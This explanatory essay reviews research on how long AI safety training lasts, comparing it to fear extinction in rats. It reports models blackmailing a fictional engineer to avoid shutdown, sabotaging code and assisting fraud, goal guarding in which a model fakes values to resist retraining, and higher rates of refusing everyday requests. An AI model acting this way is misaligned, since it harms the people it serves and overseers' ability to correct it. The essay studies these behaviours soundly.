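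These results show how durable the change was, but a durable change doesn't necessarily mean the habit was erased. Training on 2,000 examples, most of which contained cheating, raised the share of questions on which the original model followed hints from 26.1% to 70.3%. After suppression, 2,000 examples brought the rate back only to between 22% and 36%. Relearning therefore seems to have been slower than the first learning, although the two rounds of training may have differed in other ways. The habit might have been partly erased, or the effects of the suppression training might still have been counteracting it. A test of the model's internal representations, like the one Luo and colleagues used, could help distinguish these explanations.

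Developers may also be able to make good behaviour last by training it broadly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They used a language model to generate realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks, in areas such as medicine, law and education. These conversations made up 5% of a model's reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the rest.

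The researchers then trained both this model and a comparison model to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall in the comparison model | Fall in the model trained on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
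| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, and training on good traits reduced that damage only a little. The training seems mainly to have stopped the damage from spreading beyond medicine. The comparison model's scores also collapsed on tests unrelated to medicine, as one would expect from emergent misalignment, while the scores of the model trained on good traits hardly changed on two of these tests.

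The experiment does not show that the good traits were responsible, because the comparison model had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The two models therefore differed in both the 5% of training on traits and the 95% of standard training. A large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model's existing behaviour harder to change. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and call the evidence preliminary.

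They did use a better comparison in a related test, in which instructions told the models to behave like a bad medical adviser. Both models had received the same amount of reinforcement learning, but only one had trained on good traits. On five health evaluations, the average score of the model without the trait training fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the other model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. The traits seem to have helped the model resist harmful instructions. That does not guarantee resistance to fine-tuning, which, unlike an instruction, changes a model's weights. To test whether the traits also protect against retraining, the researchers would need to train the model that had only standard reinforcement learning on the same bad medical advice.

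## Is fear a good model for harm constraints in AI?

Fear is useful for thinking about harm constraints, but developers should not expect safety training to behave like it. Safety training usually begins after a language model has learned from a very large body of text, including plenty about doing harm. Because it comes second, safety training may resemble extinction more than fear learning. Training a model to avoid harm earlier and in more varied ways often makes the avoidance last longer, although few experiments separate the effect of timing from that of the amount and kind of training. However, a mistaken constraint would also last longer.

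### Matching the parts

AI researchers have described something close to extinction and relapse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a paper by Jain and colleagues (2023), who argued that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little further fine-tuning can revive what the wrapper hides. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, cites a similar argument about safety training. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) instead draws a comparison with children, who first learn about subjects such as violence at home or at school, where adults can explain them.

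The more detailed comparison with fear in the table below is an inference from the experiments already described, not a claim by any of these researchers.

| Fear learning | Nearest counterpart in a language model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | A harmful request, or a situation that offers a harmful shortcut | A tone means nothing to a rat before training. Pretraining has already taught the model a great deal about harmful requests. |
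| Shock | A low score for a harmful answer | Rats find shocks unpleasant without any training, while a score only determines how the weights change. A model that learns by imitating refusals receives no penalty at all. |
| Fear memory | The weight changes that make the model avoid harm | Animals store fear and extinction partly in different cells. Later training of a model generally changes the same weights. |
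| Extinction | Further training that weakens the avoidance | In extinction, the animal meets the cue repeatedly without the shock. Most ordinary fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests. |
| Context | The wording of the prompt, the tools available, the name given to the AI | An animal's context includes time and its internal state. A finished model has no close equivalent of either. |
| Relapse | Return of the avoidance after later training has weakened it | Fear can return with time alone. The weights of an unused model stay the same, so its avoidance can return only with a new prompt or more training. |

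An especially important mismatch is that fine-tuning on harmless material, such as school maths problems, is unlike extinction because it does not teach a model that harmful requests have become acceptable. The closest equivalent of extinction would be to fine-tune the model on harmful requests and reward it for complying. If the model's avoidance fades after maths training anyway, the training has probably overwritten something that the avoidance depended on, as happened to the game-playing agents that forgot about the edge of the hill. Rats seem to be well protected against this kind of loss. Fear is therefore a good example of the persistence that developers want, but less useful as a guide to producing it.

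### Which lesson comes first?

Bouton's rule is that the second thing an animal learns about a cue depends more on context than the first. A language model first learns, in pretraining, to continue all kinds of text, including threats, lies and instructions for crimes. Safety training then teaches it not to produce some of those continuations. This reverses the roles in the table. The tendency to produce harmful text corresponds to fear, and safety training corresponds to extinction. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around safety training, resembles renewal, and relapse would mean the return of harmful behaviour.

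Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, gave a mathematical account of why models might return to what they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. A model has limited capacity, so it fits large datasets at the expense of small ones. When a small amount of new data disturbs the model, its fit to the older datasets gets worse at rates that depend on their sizes, roughly as follows:

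change in fit to safety data / change in fit to pretraining data ≈ size of pretraining data / size of safety data

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data worsens about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

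This theory and Bouton's rule make different predictions if a developer trains a model on a small dataset and then on a much larger one. The theory predicts that the second lesson will prevail because it has more data, while Bouton's rule predicts that the first will because it was learned first. Pretraining normally comes first and uses far more data, so a model's return to its pretrained behaviour could support either idea. The theory's mathematics also assumes that the model learns from all the data at once, but developers train in stages.

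Ji and colleagues tested the theory in two ways. First, they fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a copy of each at three points. They then trained later copies on text written by earlier ones (backwards) and earlier copies on text written by later ones (forwards). Training backwards gave a lower training loss, a measure of prediction error, in all 27 comparisons. Between the first two copies of Llama 2 7B, for example, the loss on one dataset was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. But loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so if the earlier copies wrote more predictable text, the same result would appear without any pull towards pretraining.

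In the second test, the researchers fine-tuned two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster, and ended up less safe than models with less safe training. In further experiments, this effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. In extinction, by contrast, extra trials either make little difference to renewal or weaken it. The unsafe answers also trained the models towards harmful behaviour, so it is hard to tell from this experiment whether the models were returning to their pretrained behaviour or learning from the new examples.

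Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, avoided that problem by using harmless data. From 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers, they fine-tuned models on the 3,000 that would change the weights most, 3,000 from the middle of the range, or 3,000 chosen at random. They then measured each model's safety margin by changing its weights in random directions and checking how often it complied with harmful requests. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 62% of its original margin after training on the examples that would change the weights most and 83% after training on the middle ones. Llama 3.1 8B kept 72% and 88%.

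The researchers also compared each model's predictions with those of its pretrained and safety-trained versions. After the disruptive examples, Qwen was closer to the pretrained version (a distance of 0.14) than to the safety-trained one (0.25). After the middle examples, it was about equally far from both. Llama stayed much closer to its safety-trained version in both cases. So training on harmless examples can pull a model back towards its pretrained version, but how far depends on the examples. The disruptive ones mostly called for very short answers, where the safety-trained models would have written at length. They may have undone chatbot habits in general, including safety.

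Other results are evidence against the idea that earlier training prevails over later training. In Plaut's experiment, safety gains lasted whether safety training came before or after helpfulness training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, then asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios about AI. Before post-training, a model trained on extra documents about AI systems that misbehave chose the bad action 51% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary data. After identical post-training, the model trained on the extra documents chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Whatever the reason, post-training changed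 the effect of the extra documents rather than just masking it.

### Does earlier safety training last longer?

If the order of learning matters, a model that learns to avoid harm during pretraining should retain that avoidance better than one that learns it afterwards. Animal experiments also suggest that training across varied contexts should help, because extinction in several places can reduce renewal.

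Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of text, then gave them all the same standard safety training. Afterwards, almost none complied with harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems and tested them again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
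| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, with added examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with added moral lessons | 20.0% |

The researchers then marked harmful passages in the pretraining text with a warning tag, which a search procedure can use to reject risky continuations as the model generates text. This reduced the figure to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the tags only during fine-tuning.

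These are large differences between models that had looked almost equally safe. But the safety-pretrained models had also seen far more safety data, including about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of rewritten text. The experiment shows that extensive early safety training lasts well, but not how much of the benefit comes from doing it early.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same kinds of safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or not at all. The models read only safe text until the safety data was introduced. With ordinary text generation, the models that got this data from the 20% point were the safest following maths training. Introducing it at the start was best only with the search procedure that uses warning tags.

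The models that started getting safety data later also got less of it, so timing and amount changed together. However, the safest models were not always those with the most safety data, which suggests timing had some effect of its own. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety. Very early learning is not always the most durable in animals either. Infant rats forget fears that older rats retain, though the causes are probably different.

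Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of timing, on a subject unrelated to safety. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, they trained small models on general text, then on text about music, then on chemistry. For some models, they also mixed music text into the first stage. When the second stage continued until the models stopped improving, the early exposure hardly affected how well they predicted music text immediately afterward. After the chemistry training, however, the models with early exposure had forgotten less about music.

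The advantage remained when every model saw the same total amount of music text. Moving more of it to the first stage helped the models retain more, but left less for the second stage and made their immediate performance worse. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should divide the data between the two stages. Their result also suggests that safety tests can miss an important difference, because two models that pass the same test can differ in how much they will lose to later training, just as two rats that freeze equally can differ in what they remember.

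Harm constraints may not need to be introduced very early in training. In their main experiment, Tice and colleagues added documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text. Before post-training, this reduced the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions that had no matching documents. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the extra documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

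The researchers then compared different times for adding the documents. Models trained on them throughout pretraining made bad choices 13.2% of the time after post-training. Models trained on them only in the last 1% or so of training before post-training made bad choices 15.2% of the time, with about a tenth as many documents. If the documents had to come first, adding them late should have worked much less well. The gap is small enough to be chance, since the researchers did only one training run for each condition. The questions offered just two written options, which is very different from a situation that tempts a capable agent to do harm.

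*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a method used even later in training, called on-policy distillation. It uses the safety-pretrained model from Maini and colleagues' project as a teacher for a standard model of the same size. The student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's predictions about them. After maths training, the student was safer than a comparable model with ordinary safety post-training. It was also more useful than its teacher. The student had not learned safety during its own pretraining, so part of the benefit must come from what a model learns or how it learns it, rather than when it does so.

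Developers can also try to stop a model from learning something harmful. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Models trained on the filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, while earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps.

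This persistence is impressive, but the models were ignorant of the subject rather than inclined to avoid it, like a rat that has never met a danger and so has no fear of it to lose. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and none of the tested defences withstood an attack that combined such prompts with fine-tuning. Filtering probably works best when causing harm requires specialist facts. A model needs no such facts to lie or threaten, and in Maini and colleagues' experiment, training on only the safest text made models less safe, presumably because they had never learned to recognise a harmful request.

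### Safety training that fails in a new setting

The closest parallel to renewal comes from Anthropic's Claude models. In 2025, Anthropic reported tests in which models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude 4 did this largely because of a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary conversation, but in the tests the model had to act on its own with software tools. They argue that in this unfamiliar setting, the model went back to what pretraining had taught it about AI characters in dramatic stories.

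The AI's name also seemed to be part of the context. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the instructions gave the AI a different name. However, the comparison with renewal is loose. In a renewal experiment, the rat has already gone through extinction with the same tone. Claude had little practice with situations like those in the tests, so its safety training may not have generalised to them.

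Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to act unethically in situations that closely resembled the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also included ethical reasoning about the situation, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

A very different dataset consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. Three million tokens of this material produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how it should behave, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

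The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AI characters behaving admirably. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, they added descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the tests improved faster. As with extinction in several chambers, training in more varied contexts carried over better to a new context.

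Fear conditioning has no equivalent to the experiments on giving models reasons for a constraint. A rat learns that a tone predicts a shock, but it doesn't learn why anyone should avoid causing harm. If explanations help a model apply a constraint in unfamiliar situations, developers have a method that they could not have taken from research on fear conditioning.

This work provides less evidence about persistence. The benefits of the documents survived a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round itself trained the models to avoid harm. A stronger test would train them for a long time towards a different goal. Frontier models also still behave harmfully. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes them sabotaging code and assisting fraud, among other failures.

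### When a lasting constraint is wrong

A developer can train a constraint badly, or circumstances can change after training, as they did for Solomon's dogs when the shocks stopped. A method that makes constraints last will preserve bad ones as well as good, and may spread them to harmless cases.

OpenAI's experiment with training on good traits gives one measure of this spread. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the model trained on good traits refused 2.7% of representative everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for a model that had the same amount of standard training. On alignment tests, where refusing is more often appropriate, the rates were 23.9% and 13.2%, respectively.

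Some of the extra refusals of everyday requests may have been justified, and the researchers do not report how many were mistakes. The model did not improve mainly by refusing more often. When the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused, the model trained on good traits still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

A harder problem is keeping the system open to correction. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it allows the people responsible for it to correct it, retrain it or switch it off. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite Soares and colleagues (2015) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) in support of this aim. The concern is that a capable system might rigidly pursue one interpretation of its goal, even though people had specified the goal incompletely or were unsure what they wanted. A constraint that no later training can change would have the same fault.

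The conflict is partly technical, because a developer repairing a mistaken constraint and an attacker removing a good one can both use fine-tuning, and the same training changes the weights in the same way whoever runs it. Making the weights harder to change would therefore obstruct both. Developers who keep the weights private can control who trains the model, so they need this protection against attackers less, though they still need protection from their own accidents. Once they publish the weights, anyone can retrain the model.

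A model could also resist correction through its own behaviour. Tice and colleagues discuss goal guarding, in which a model recognises that it is in training and pretends to have the values its developers want, so that training doesn't change its existing preferences. They suggest that good pretraining might reduce this risk, because a model that starts post-training close to the intended values may be less likely to acquire the wrong ones and then defend them. They have not tested this. Goal guarding could also protect a well-meant constraint that turned out to be mistaken.

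In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tried to measure how far models resist legitimate instructions. They asked two models whether an online platform should remove or allow 500 medical claims and 500 posts from a collection of hate speech and other messages. The models first decided without a policy. They then judged everything they had wanted to remove again under a more permissive policy, and everything they had allowed again under a stricter one. The researchers call the share of unchanged decisions inertia.

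| Model and material | Unchanged under the permissive policy | Unchanged under the stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical claims | 30.6% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B, medical claims | 20.0% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hate speech | 49.1% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B, hate speech | 26.6% | 41.9% |

In all four comparisons, the models changed fewer decisions under the stricter policy than under the permissive one. One might expect the reverse if they treated harm as animals treat danger.

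But a model that keeps its decision after the policy changes may be applying the new policy correctly rather than resisting it. The stricter medical policy still permits claims with mainstream scientific support, so a model that had allowed such a claim was right to keep allowing it. The permissive policy still removes claims that contradict the scientific consensus. Barreto and colleagues nevertheless counted every initial removal as a conflict with the permissive policy and every initial approval as a conflict with the stricter one.

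When they fine-tuned Llama on the stricter hate-speech policy, it changed 75% of its earlier approvals of hateful posts and 79% of those of offensive posts, but only 5% of those of posts that human labellers had classed as neither. This is roughly what the policy required, so the figures in the table probably overstate resistance, perhaps greatly. A proper measure would count only the cases in which the written policy calls for a different decision.

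Persistence might also be selective, so that a model resists harmful changes but accepts good ones. Jagadeesh and colleagues offer some evidence for this. Besides telling models to act as a bad medical adviser, they gave them instructions designed to produce unacceptable answers about mental health. These instructions lowered the average score by 0.211 for the model with standard training, but by only 0.032 for the model trained on good traits. When they told both models to act as a careful, helpful medical adviser, the standard model's score rose from 0.395 to 0.483 and the other's from 0.455 to 0.548. The model trained on good traits was therefore harder to steer towards harm than the standard model, but about as easy to steer towards better answers.

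This is encouraging, but it does not test correction. The helpful instructions asked the model to do more of what its training had already rewarded. A developer who corrects a mistaken constraint asks a model to do something its training has discouraged. Suppose a model has learned to withhold information about dangerous drug doses, and a hospital needs that information to treat overdoses. A useful test would check whether the model gives the information to the hospital but still withholds it from someone planning a poisoning. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that openness to correction remained a relative weakness of recent models.

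Extinction suggests one way to design such exceptions. It depends on context, which is a problem for patients with phobias but could be useful in an AI system. Developers could train a broad constraint first and then teach narrow exceptions that apply only in approved settings, so that the constraint still applies everywhere else. The model would need a reliable way to recognise those settings. A claim in the prompt that the user works at a hospital would not be enough, because anyone can type it.
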